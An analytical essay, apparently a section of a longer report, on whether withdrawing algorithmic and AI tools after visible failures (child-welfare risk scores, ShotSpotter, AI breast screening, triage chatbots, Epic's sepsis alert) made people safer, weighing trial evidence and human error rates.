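American agencies receive about four million calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large Colorado county chooses which families to investigate. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers reviews it, looks up the family's history with the agency and decides whether to send an investigator. The county investigates about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Many of the families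 it doesn't investigate never learn that anyone reported them.

Needless investigations and missed cases both do harm, but only missed cases tend to become public. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, note that a needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family, while a missed case can lead to a child's death, bad publicity and political pressure. They would therefore expect agencies to investigate too much.

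The Colorado model was trained on about 500,000 past records. It uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's earlier contact with the agency, to estimate the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. The team sees this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. When one of two children later enters foster care and the other does not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 76% of the time.

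The score leaves out the new allegation, which the team knows about. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history may score 20 even when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse.

Foster care is also only a stand-in for harm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the first such score in 2016. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. The county dropped that part because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

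The developers of Allegheny's tool looked back at 18 calls from 2010 to 2014 about children who were later killed or gravely injured by maltreatment. Human screeners working without a score had dismissed eight of the calls.

### Illinois and the deaths its program missed

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its partner Mindshare Technology. The program searched the department's files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 program after it failed to flag children who then died. She said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

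The program also appeared to raise too many alarms. The Chicago Tribune reported that the program had rated about 4,100 children at 90% or more. If those scores were probabilities, about 3,700 of the children would have been expected to die or suffer serious injury.

Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death and severe maltreatment, and was never a forecast. It admitted that the wording on the department's portal was confusing and said it had corrected the wording. It added that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. It also blamed the state's data, which the department acknowledged had multiple errors.

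The missed deaths alone are weak evidence of whether the program was any good. A program that flags 3% of cases and catches 30% of the deaths catches ten times as many as flagging the same number of cases at random would. It still misses 70% of the deaths, any of which could become a news story. To judge the program, the department needed to know what share of deaths fell among the flagged cases, and what share its caseworkers would have recognised without help. Neither number was part of the public argument over the program.

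The Tribune found two faults behind the misses. The files in two of the fatal cases were full of data-entry errors, and the program did not link many children's investigations to those of their siblings or of other adults in the home. Failing to link records can affect any family with more than one child. Caseworkers use the same bad files, but a person reading them may notice that a brother's record is missing.

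A visible failure did lead Illinois to withdraw the program, and that failure was quite informative. There is no evidence that the program was safer overall than the caseworkers, so Illinois may have lost nothing, however long the withdrawal lasted. The state also planned to improve the way it links investigations, which would help caseworkers with or without a score. People often treat one algorithm's failure as evidence against others, but the withdrawal did not immediately spread to other agencies. Eckerd said that seven other states were using variants of the program.

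### Oregon's move to a checklist

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018, taking the idea from Allegheny County, and stopped using it at the end of June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the state announced the decision weeks after an Associated Press review of the Allegheny tool. Allegheny's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations when the county first introduced it. After the story appeared, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon questioned the state's child-welfare department about racial bias.

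The state gave other reasons. It told staff by email that after "extensive analysis" the hotline would drop the algorithm to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, declined to describe the disparities. He said that officials had long been considering a change to their process, and that the old tool could not work with the new process. The press coverage may therefore only have hastened a decision the state was already making.

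The news from Pennsylvania was weak evidence about Oregon's tool because Oregon had restricted its model to the state's own child-welfare data and added a "fairness correction" meant to counter racial bias. An internal audit of Oregon's results would have been much better evidence. The email implies that the state had one, but Sunderland would not elaborate on it.

Oregon's replacement was Structured Decision Making, a checklist that many agencies use. A worker answers standard questions about the report, and the answers add or subtract points to give a risk score. Haim and Vaithianathan write that agencies in different states use the same weights, usually without testing them locally. Vaithianathan has built several of the competing machine-learning tools. Oregon thus replaced one formula with a simpler one that relies more on what the worker reports, and returned only partly to human judgment.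 Neither the state nor anyone else has published the relevant comparison, between the old score and the checklist.

### Trials of similar scores

The best evidence on how a score affects children's safety comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills ran in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The child-protection team could look up the score for about half of the families and saw no score for the rest. Workers could ignore the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records.

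Children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of five kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference in injury admissions that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). The difference in the index is just within the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills did not say in advance how they would combine its five components, though they chose the components before the trial.

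The 2025 version of the study estimated that injury admissions fell by 29% among the 3,431 children reported in the trial's first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned to restrict the analysis to these children, but doing so made sense because the hospital records stopped in June 2022, leaving little follow-up for children reported later. The newer figure most likely covers all 4,681 children, including those with only a few months of records. The smaller of the two figures is the safer guide. The 29% estimate was itself imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 51%.

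The teams investigated the same share of families as before, and no more of those with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes recorded more discussion of who was in the household and what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score let teams review a family's history quickly, which left them more attention for the new allegation. They estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. In many laboratory comparisons, AI does better alone than with a human, but these workers had information that the model lacked.

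*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) presents results from a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Despite the similar totals, this trial is separate from the Colorado one, which covered 4,681 children and had a different research team. But Vaithianathan helped to build both scores, so the trials tested closely related designs.

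In Northampton, supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Little changed for lower-risk children. People later made fewer new reports of maltreatment, and Baron and colleagues found no sign that racial gaps widened. The fall in reports is good news, but it may partly reflect that children in foster care had left the homes that the earlier reports concerned. The trial also provides little evidence about a riskier use of the score, which is to remove a human check. LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co* describes an arrangement in which a supervisor did not have to read a report that the screener had dismissed if its score was between 1 and 8.

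Other studies are less favourable. Haim and Vaithianathan examined a western county whose computer system could show the score to morning teams but not to afternoon teams. Morning teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk families. The score had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and its influence faded over time. The Social Science Research Council summarises a study of more than a million investigations in 121 counties, in which risk models did not reduce later confirmed maltreatment. Unlike the hotline, agencies in that study used the models after an investigation had begun.

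### Race and the Allegheny score

A charge of racial bias helped to unsettle Oregon, and Allegheny's records can be used to test it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared neglect reports from before and after the county introduced its score in August 2016. Before the score, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child than if it involved a White child. The score narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about half, or 1.7 points.

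This is compatible with the criticism of the tool. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found that the algorithm flagged a disproportionate number of Black families, and the county called that work "hypothetical" because staff could always overrule the score. A score learned from a biased history may flag too many Black families if used alone, while staff who see it may still treat families more equally than staff who don't. An agency deciding whether to drop a score needs to compare staff decisions made with and without it.

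Rittenhouse and colleagues could not assign the score at random, so another change in the county might explain part of the result, although they found similar trends in the two groups before 2016. They judged errors partly by later removals, which the agency decides. Two of the three researchers also disclose in the 2024 draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, that the county had hired them to build the tool. The Colorado trial is more independent but can add little on race because only 4% of its children were Black.

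### What the trials imply about the abandoned tools

No trial tested the tools that Illinois and Oregon dropped. The trials are nearly irrelevant to Illinois, because its program was meant to predict a rarer outcome, used faulty files and came from a different supplier.

Oregon's tool was more like the tested ones. It was a hotline score modelled on Allegheny's and, like Colorado's, it drew mainly on child-welfare records. Replacing it with a checklist could have led to enough extra injuries to be worth investigating. In the first-year group of the Colorado trial, children without the score averaged 0.21 injury admissions each, or 2,100 per 10,000 children. A 21% reduction would prevent about 440 of those admissions. If Oregon's score had half that effect and the checklist had a quarter of it, the switch would mean about 110 more admissions for every 10,000 children reported. Both fractions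 are guesses, and if the checklist works as well as the score did, the switch would cause no extra admissions.

Judged by the five premises, Oregon's switch to a checklist was probably a loss, though its size is unknown. The state's tool was plausibly net safer than unaided screeners, but nobody has shown that it was safer than the checklist. The prominent failure occurred in another agency's system and was weak evidence about Oregon's own, and the state gave other reasons for the change. The checklist has been in use for more than four years, long enough for a small difference in safety to matter.

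Other agencies have moved the other way. FREOPP, an American think tank that favours risk models, lists their use in Los Angeles County, several Colorado counties and the state of Idaho, and describes a March 2026 federal brief that supports these models. FREOPP also reports an association between Allegheny's score and 23% fewer child deaths and near-deaths, but the Colorado trial is better evidence.

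### ShotSpotter and emergency calls in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on buildings and lamp posts. Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and locates them, a reviewer at the company listens for mistakes, and the police send officers. By May 2018 Chicago had it in the 12 of its 22 police districts with the worst gun violence. ShotSpotter supplements 911 calls from residents, who report only about 12% of gunfire, according to one estimate from Washington and Oakland. That estimate uses ShotSpotter's own alerts as the count of shots, so any false alerts would make the 12% figure too low.

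Mayor Brandon Johnson announced in February 2024 that Chicago would give up ShotSpotter. Critics had complained about its accuracy for years, and in 2021 the city's inspector general and the MacArthur Justice Center both published evidence that many alerts led officers to nothing useful. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* reports that Johnson also cited the system's role in the police killing of 13-year-old Adam Toledo. His death was far more salient than a false alert, but it bears on what happens when officers arrive expecting a gunman and does not show that the alert was wrong.

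The sensors went live district by district, so researchers could measure a less visible harm. Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, compared districts before and after they got the system with districts that did not yet have it. With the system in place, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an officer for the most urgent 911 calls, an increase of 23%, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. Arrests at these calls fell by 8 to 9%, and by 14% for domestic battery.

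The delays appear to come from a shortage of officers. Chicago gave every alert the same priority as an urgent 911 call, and about 70 alerts a day each took around 20 minutes to investigate. With three or so officers at each scene, that used about 75 officer-hours a day. The delays were longest when few officers were on duty. The arrival times are less certain than the dispatch times because officers did not record their arrival in about 45% of cases. Topper and Ferrazares also found weak evidence that victims were less often injured in gun-related 911 calls. Their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources* in July 2026.

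ShotSpotter's defenders rightly say that it gets police to gunfire faster. Its maker, SoundThinking, cites Chicago police data in which officers reached incidents reported only by ShotSpotter about 2.4 minutes sooner than those reported only by 911 calls. Responses to everybody else could still have slowed. The system took officers' time from callers such as a woman reporting a violent husband and gave it to possible shootings that nobody had called in, which shifted risk from gunshot victims to victims of other crimes.

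ShotSpotter's net effect on gun violence looks small. The criminologist Eric Piza, whose team ran what Vital City calls the largest evaluation of the technology, compared covered areas of Chicago with similar areas that had no sensors. Police recovered more illegal guns in the covered areas, but fatal and non-fatal shootings did not fall, and police did not solve more of them.

### After the switch-off

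Chicago turned off the sensors in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then answered urgent calls, other than gunshot calls, faster than before, and that the improvement was greatest where there had been sensors. The project made the comparison in two ways:

| Comparison | Areas that had sensors | Other areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the switch-off | 4.2 minutes faster | 2.0 minutes faster | 2.2 minutes |
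| January to September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.4 minutes faster | 1.1 minutes faster | 1.3 minutes |

In SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, objects that the first comparison sets a summer against a winter, when crime is lower. The criticism is fair, because the project's monthly data show that areas with sensors were slower than the others from April to June and became much faster only in December, three months after the switch-off. Clark also claims that comparing the same months in different years would show almost nothing, but the project's second comparison still shows a difference of 1.3 minutes.

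Clark's other objections are harder to answer. The analysis leaves out gunshot calls, which the system was built to speed up, compares the city's most violent areas with much safer ones, and reports no statistical tests. At most, the 1.3-minute figure agrees in direction with the delays Topper and Ferrazares found when the sensors were installed.

Crime was also falling across the city. In areas that had sensors, violent crime fell by 11% and homicide by 32% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. This does not show that the switch-off was harmless, because homicides might have fallen further with the sensors on. The fall in crime also makes the response-time figures weaker evidence, since less crime means fewer urgent calls and more free officers, especially in the areas that had the most crime.

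### The estimate of lives lost

The strongest case against Chicago's decision comes from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre separate from the Justice Project. By SoundThinking's account, it compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. Victims were about 4 percentage points less likely to die where there were sensors, and the overall death rate was 17%. Over the 2,124 shootings in those districts in 2023, that difference would amount to 85 lives a year. The Crime Lab estimated about a three in four chance that the technology saves lives on this scale.

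If the estimate is right, the switch-off would account for more than 100 deaths by December 2026, even with a third fewer shootings. But a system that cut a victim's risk of dying by a quarter should also have reduced fatal shootings by about a quarter, and Piza's team found no reduction. In Camden, New Jersey, ambulances reached victims faster after ShotSpotter alerts, but mortality did not change. The sensors may also lower the recorded death rate without saving anyone, by leading police to wounded people who would otherwise go unrecorded. However, they would have to add about 30% more victims to the records to explain the whole difference.

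To test whether ending gunshot detection in September 2024 made shootings deadlier, Chicago could compare the share of shooting victims who died in each district before and after the change. Homicide counts cannot settle the question because they also fall when there are fewer shootings. Hospital records would include most victims the police missed.

As far as anyone can tell, Chicago fails the first premise, because the system's net effect on safety is disputed and the evidence on urgent calls counts against it. The second premise holds only in part, since Johnson cited years of doubts about reliability as well as a high-profile death. The city also had more than one failure to go on, because Piza had shown officials the evaluation's results a couple of weeks before the announcement. The sensors have been off for more than two years, long enough for any harm to build up. Chicago's reversion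 is more likely than Oregon's to have done no harm, because researchers had tested Chicago's system itself and found it lacking, while scores similar to Oregon's had good results in trials.

The city could also have kept the sensors and changed how it responded to the alerts. The delays were worst when officers were scarce, so at those times dispatchers could have ranked alerts that no caller had confirmed below urgent 911 calls. Some victims whom nobody had called about would then have waited longer, but they would still have had a better chance than with no alert.

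## Hospital screening, triage and shelved tools

An automated process for breast screening has been tested in a randomized trial, followed by a count of the mistakes in both groups. Few other hospital uses of AI have evidence this good, and the dispute over Chicago's gunshot sensors lacked evidence of this kind.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this with a less laborious method at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of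 the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. Radiologists made the final decision on every examination.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two arrangements. Its main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Interval cancers are the closest thing a screening programme has to a count of the cancers it misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the results in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier findings.

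| Per 10,000 women screened | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 64 | 50 |
| Interval cancers | 15.5 | 17.6 |
| False alarms | 146 | 145 |
| Readings by radiologists | 11,500 | 20,700 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers, did 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI arrangement if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% above the rate with ordinary screening. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the arrangement narrowly passed. This is good evidence that cutting the reading work did not let many more cancers through, but it does not establish that fewer got through.

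The benefit to patients is also smaller than one might expect from the 29%. Radiologists with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about 2 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the other 12 would probably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and a few might never have caused problems. Of the 76 extra cancers in the trial, 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue and might never do so. Treating a harmless cancer harms the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade in situ cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which reduces this concern but does not eliminate it.

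The imaginary screening programme, with 20 misses per 10,000 scans for people and 12 for the AI, therefore overstated the AI's advantage. A real programme that screened a million women and went back to double reading should expect about 210 more interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 620 more to 320 fewer. The increase in workload is much more certain. Radiologists would have to do about 920,000 more readings, a year's work for some 180 people reading 5,000 examinations each. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so the most likely harm from going back may be longer waits.

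The trial used one AI product and one make of scanner in one country, and did not record race. A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites with scanners from five makers. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

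But the German radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some used it for the examinations it had already tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically and checked the correction in several ways, but random assignment would have been more reliable. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ, and the researchers had not yet counted interval cancers. The study is useful mainly because it shows a similar gain in ordinary clinics, with 119 radiologists who were still learning to use the tool.

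### What one missed cancer would show

Suppose a newspaper reports that a woman learned she had breast cancer a year after an AI-supported programme cleared her. The trial had 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. At those rates, a programme that screened a million women would have about 1,550 with AI and 1,760 without. There would be patients like her either way, so her case is almost no evidence of which way is safer.

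An interval cancer might not involve a reading mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists went back to the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing that a cancer had followed. They judged that the original readers had missed 8 (17%), that 19 (41%) had left no sign on the image, and that the other 19 had left faint signs of varying importance. An AI model marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

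The German study suggests that the software's misses could get much more publicity than its successes. When a radiologist passed an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning. Those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Any of those 20 would make a striking story about a computer missing a cancer, while the 204 diagnoses would probably get less attention.

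An investigator should still review the case file, because a single case could be informative. If the software gave the examination a low score and only one radiologist read it, a second reader might have seen the tumour, and the patient would have a valid complaint about the new arrangement. If the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, withdrawing the software would remove the part that worked. German radiologists rejected about half of the warnings they saw, and nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were errors.

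A miss is also more worrying in the first weeks at a new site than after two steady years, because the system's thresholds may not yet suit the site's data. Google tried its mammography system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live data differed enough from the earlier test data that the thresholds needed resetting. A second or third miss of the same kind is more worrying than the first. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers and those without it found 40. This type is often hard to see on a mammogram. Chance could easily explain the gap, but a run of missed lobular cancers would be a reason to look at it again. A programme couldn't send those cases to two radiologists, as it could with images from an old scanner, because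 nobody knows a cancer's type before finding it.

Programmes can count the cancers found at screening, which is a faster check than newspaper stories or interval cancers, which take two years to accumulate. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screens 10,000 women a month should find about 64 cancers with AI and 50 without, so a fall to the lower rate would be fairly clear after three months. The check is imperfect because finding more harmless cancers also raises the count.

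### Human error in emergency triage

Human performance at triage is unusually well measured in emergency departments. Nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, and most American departments use a five-level scale called the Emergency Severity Index. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments from 2016 to 2020, comparing each patient's assigned level with the care they went on to need. For instance, a patient assigned to the middle level who then needed life-saving treatment counted as under-triaged.

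By this measure, nurses put 32.2% of patients in the wrong level. They rated 28.9% of patients too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough, but nurses using the scale still recognised only 66% of critically ill patients. Sax and colleagues classed about 58,000 of the under-triaged visits as meaningful errors, or roughly 32 a day across the 21 departments. The under-triage rate at the worst department was three times that at the best.

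These rates partly reflect hindsight, because the nurse had a few minutes and the researchers had the whole record. An AI judged this way would also look worse than it was. A fair comparison needs the nurse and the AI to assess the same patients from the same information.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage ratings by nurses and two chatbots with physicians' ratings of about 1,500 patients. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians 76.1% of the time, nurses 53.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. Replacing the nurses' ratings with ChatGPT 4o's would have brought a hospital closer to its physicians' judgment, while using Grok 3's would have moved it further away, so a failure by Grok 3 would have been a poor reason to distrust ChatGPT 4o.

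The largest recent test is less encouraging. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* ran seven language models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital where physicians do the triage, so it had no nurses to compare the models with. The two best models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, chose the same triage level as the physicians 61.7% of the time, and the instant version of GPT-5 did badly on every measure. Both studies also treat the physician as correct, so they measure agreement with doctors. Neither shows whether patients would have fared better or worse, which a hospital would need to know before deciding whether to withdraw a triage tool.

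Some hospitals now have AI take patients' calls before a nurse does. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In the pilot, the proportion of calls that went straight to a nurse fell by almost two-thirds. That figure measures workload. If an urgent call is misrouted, Duke will need to know how often that happened when nurses took more of these calls directly to put the error in proportion.

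### Chatbots that advise patients at home

The least favourable findings concern chatbots that the public uses without a clinician. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the chatbot on 60 invented patients. They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once.

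Those 64 answers concerned only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 further answers about stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. Strangely, when patients had suicidal thoughts, it showed a crisis-line banner more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one. A defect like that can affect every user, and a single example would justify an urgent repair.

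Researchers in Australia then questioned the 52%. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same written cases, without the variations, to six other models. The models under-rated 17% of the emergencies when they had to answer with a letter from A to D, as in the original test, and 50% when they could answer in their own words. But every free-text error was advice to see a doctor the same day, which has no separate place on the four-letter scale, and many answers told patients what to check before deciding. The rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. This criticism doesn't show that the chatbots are safe, because people use them in free text, and someone with a severe asthma attack may need help sooner than a same-day appointment.

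| Test | Serious cases rated less urgent than they should be |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and ketoacidosis | 52% |
| Six other models, same cases, answer by letter | 17% |
| Six other models, same cases, answer in free text | 50% |
| ChatGPT-5.5, 50 high-risk respiratory cases | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, same 50 cases | 16% |
| Grok 4.1, same 50 cases | 22% |

The respiratory results come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They look better, but the cases are different, and changing the questions can change the rate as much as changing the model.

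These figures cannot usefully be compared with the 34% of critically ill patients whom Californian nurses failed to recognise, because the nurses had real patients in front of them and could take a pulse, while the chatbots had tidy written summaries of cases that researchers had chosen. Nurses also would not take over if OpenAI withdrew the product. Its users would search the web, ask a relative, ring an advice line or wait. The human baseline that matters is the error rate across that mixture, which none of these three studies measured.

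The chatbots' stated confidence gives little help in finding the doubtful cases, which makes it hard to compromise by sending only those to a person. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each model how confident it was. The models reported high confidence about 96% of the time, including in all 23 cases where a chatbot under-rated a psychiatric emergency.

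### The Epic sepsis alert

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a sepsis alert from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic patient records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt antibiotics. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The alert scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

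At a typical setting, the alert would have fired for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843 had sepsis, and it would have missed another 1,709 patients who did. Doctors had already given prompt antibiotics to most of those 843. Only 183 had not received timely treatment, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient the tool might have helped.

The alert also relied on the suspicions of the doctors it was supposed to warn. A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) looked only at scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors request when they suspect a serious infection. Those scores ranked septic patients above others 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

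Michigan had already switched the alert off by then. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital did so in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and set off false alerts. No single death prompted the decision. Judging by later evidence, it was sound, since the hospital lost at most a small number of early warnings and spared its staff thousands of false ones.

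In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model, with different data, a different definition of when sepsis begins and advice to tune it to each hospital's own patients before use. The old results therefore don't show that the new version performs badly. But by advising hospitals to tune the model, Epic also acknowledged that one accuracy figure won't hold everywhere. Each hospital therefore needs a test like Michigan's, including a count of the patients its doctors would have treated in time anyway.

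### What hospitals have shelved

Reporting from 2026 suggests that hospitals mostly drop AI tools for more ordinary reasons than a public error. Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of a cancer registry tool because its accuracy levelled off near 80%. Registrars go through patient records and code each cancer's type, stage and treatment for researchers and health agencies. Whether stopping the trial helped or hurt depends on how often registrars make mistakes on the same records. If they are right 95% of the time, the tool made four times as many errors. Even if they are right only 80% of the time, the tool would be cheaper but no safer. Registry mistakes distort statistics but seldom affect the patient concerned.

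Whether 80% is good enough depends on the task. It would be poor for recording the stage of a cancer but might be useful for choosing which reports a registrar should read first. *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), which draws lessons from the cancer registry of British Columbia, recommends defining the problem by what the organisation needs rather than by technical accuracy alone. That registry took the opposite course from Nebraska, training its own system on two years of data that registrars had checked and running a pilot in the autumn of 2022. According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, deployment was then fairly quick because the registry's experts understood how the system reached its decisions.

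Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that hospital technology chiefs are dropping other tools because patients ignored them or Epic's own software made them redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown, a health system in Nevada. Many projects never get past the pilot stage. A Google Cloud executive quoted by Hughes (2026) in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* blames unpredictable costs and technical complexity, though Google has a commercial interest in what hospitals buy instead.

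Removing a camera that was preventing falls can harm patients, so a hospital should count falls with and without it before ending the contract.

There is no documented case of a hospital withdrawing a tool shown to be safer than its staff because of one visible error. Michigan's sepsis alert doesn't qualify, because the tool was poor and the problem was a flood of false alarms rather than one visible error. Such a case would be easiest to recognise in breast screening, where AI has been compared with ordinary reading, but screening is moving towards AI. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it.

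The absence of documented cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because hospitals seldom announce that they have stopped using a piece of software. Without a baseline for human performance, even the people who ordered a harmful withdrawal could mistake it for a sensible one.

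## Comparing AI and human error rates in incident reports

A hospital that has never measured its staff's errors can still quickly compare them with the AI's by counting incident reports. The comparison can be wrong if people record the AI's mistakes more or less often than the staff's.

In the imaginary screening programme, the AI misses 12 tumours per 10,000 scans and human readers miss 20. Suppose the supplier's contract requires the programme to log every AI miss, but the programme logs a human miss only if the patient complains, which happens for 15% of human misses. The log then shows 12 misses per 10,000 scans for the AI and 3 for the human readers. The AI appears to miss four times as many tumours as the staff, but it misses 40% fewer. The detection gap is the share of AI errors that get noticed and recorded minus the share of human errors that do, which here is 85 percentage points.

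Dividing 3 by 0.15 gives the true human rate of 20, but few programmes would know the 15%. They may not need the exact figure, because the human rate is higher than the AI's 12 whenever the log catches less than 25% of human misses (3 ÷ 0.25 = 12). The programme could take 100 tumours that a cancer registry shows its readers missed and look each one up in the log. If it found 15, the 95% confidence interval for the share logged would run from about 9% to 24%, and even at 24% the AI would have the lower miss rate.

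A constant reporting gap does less damage to comparisons over time. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often it does harm per use. They recommend estimating trends in harm and in exposure separately, partly because a stable reporting bias affects a trend less than a total. If a log captures the same share of AI misses every year, a doubling of recorded misses per scan means the AI's miss rate has doubled. A log can therefore show that an AI is getting worse, even if it can't show whether the AI is worse than the staff. But a newspaper story that prompts everybody to report more would distort the trend.

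### What the current schemes collect

The most detailed reporting scheme covers automated cars in the United States. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the rules since June 16, 2025. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or led to a tow. It has until the middle of the next month to report lesser crashes that did more than $1,000 of damage. Below that figure, it must report a crash only if its own car was the sole vehicle involved or hit something. The rules cover crashes in which the automation was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds, and they extend to allegations the company has not checked, such as a claim in a lawsuit. Human drivers have no comparable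 duty, which widens the detection gap.

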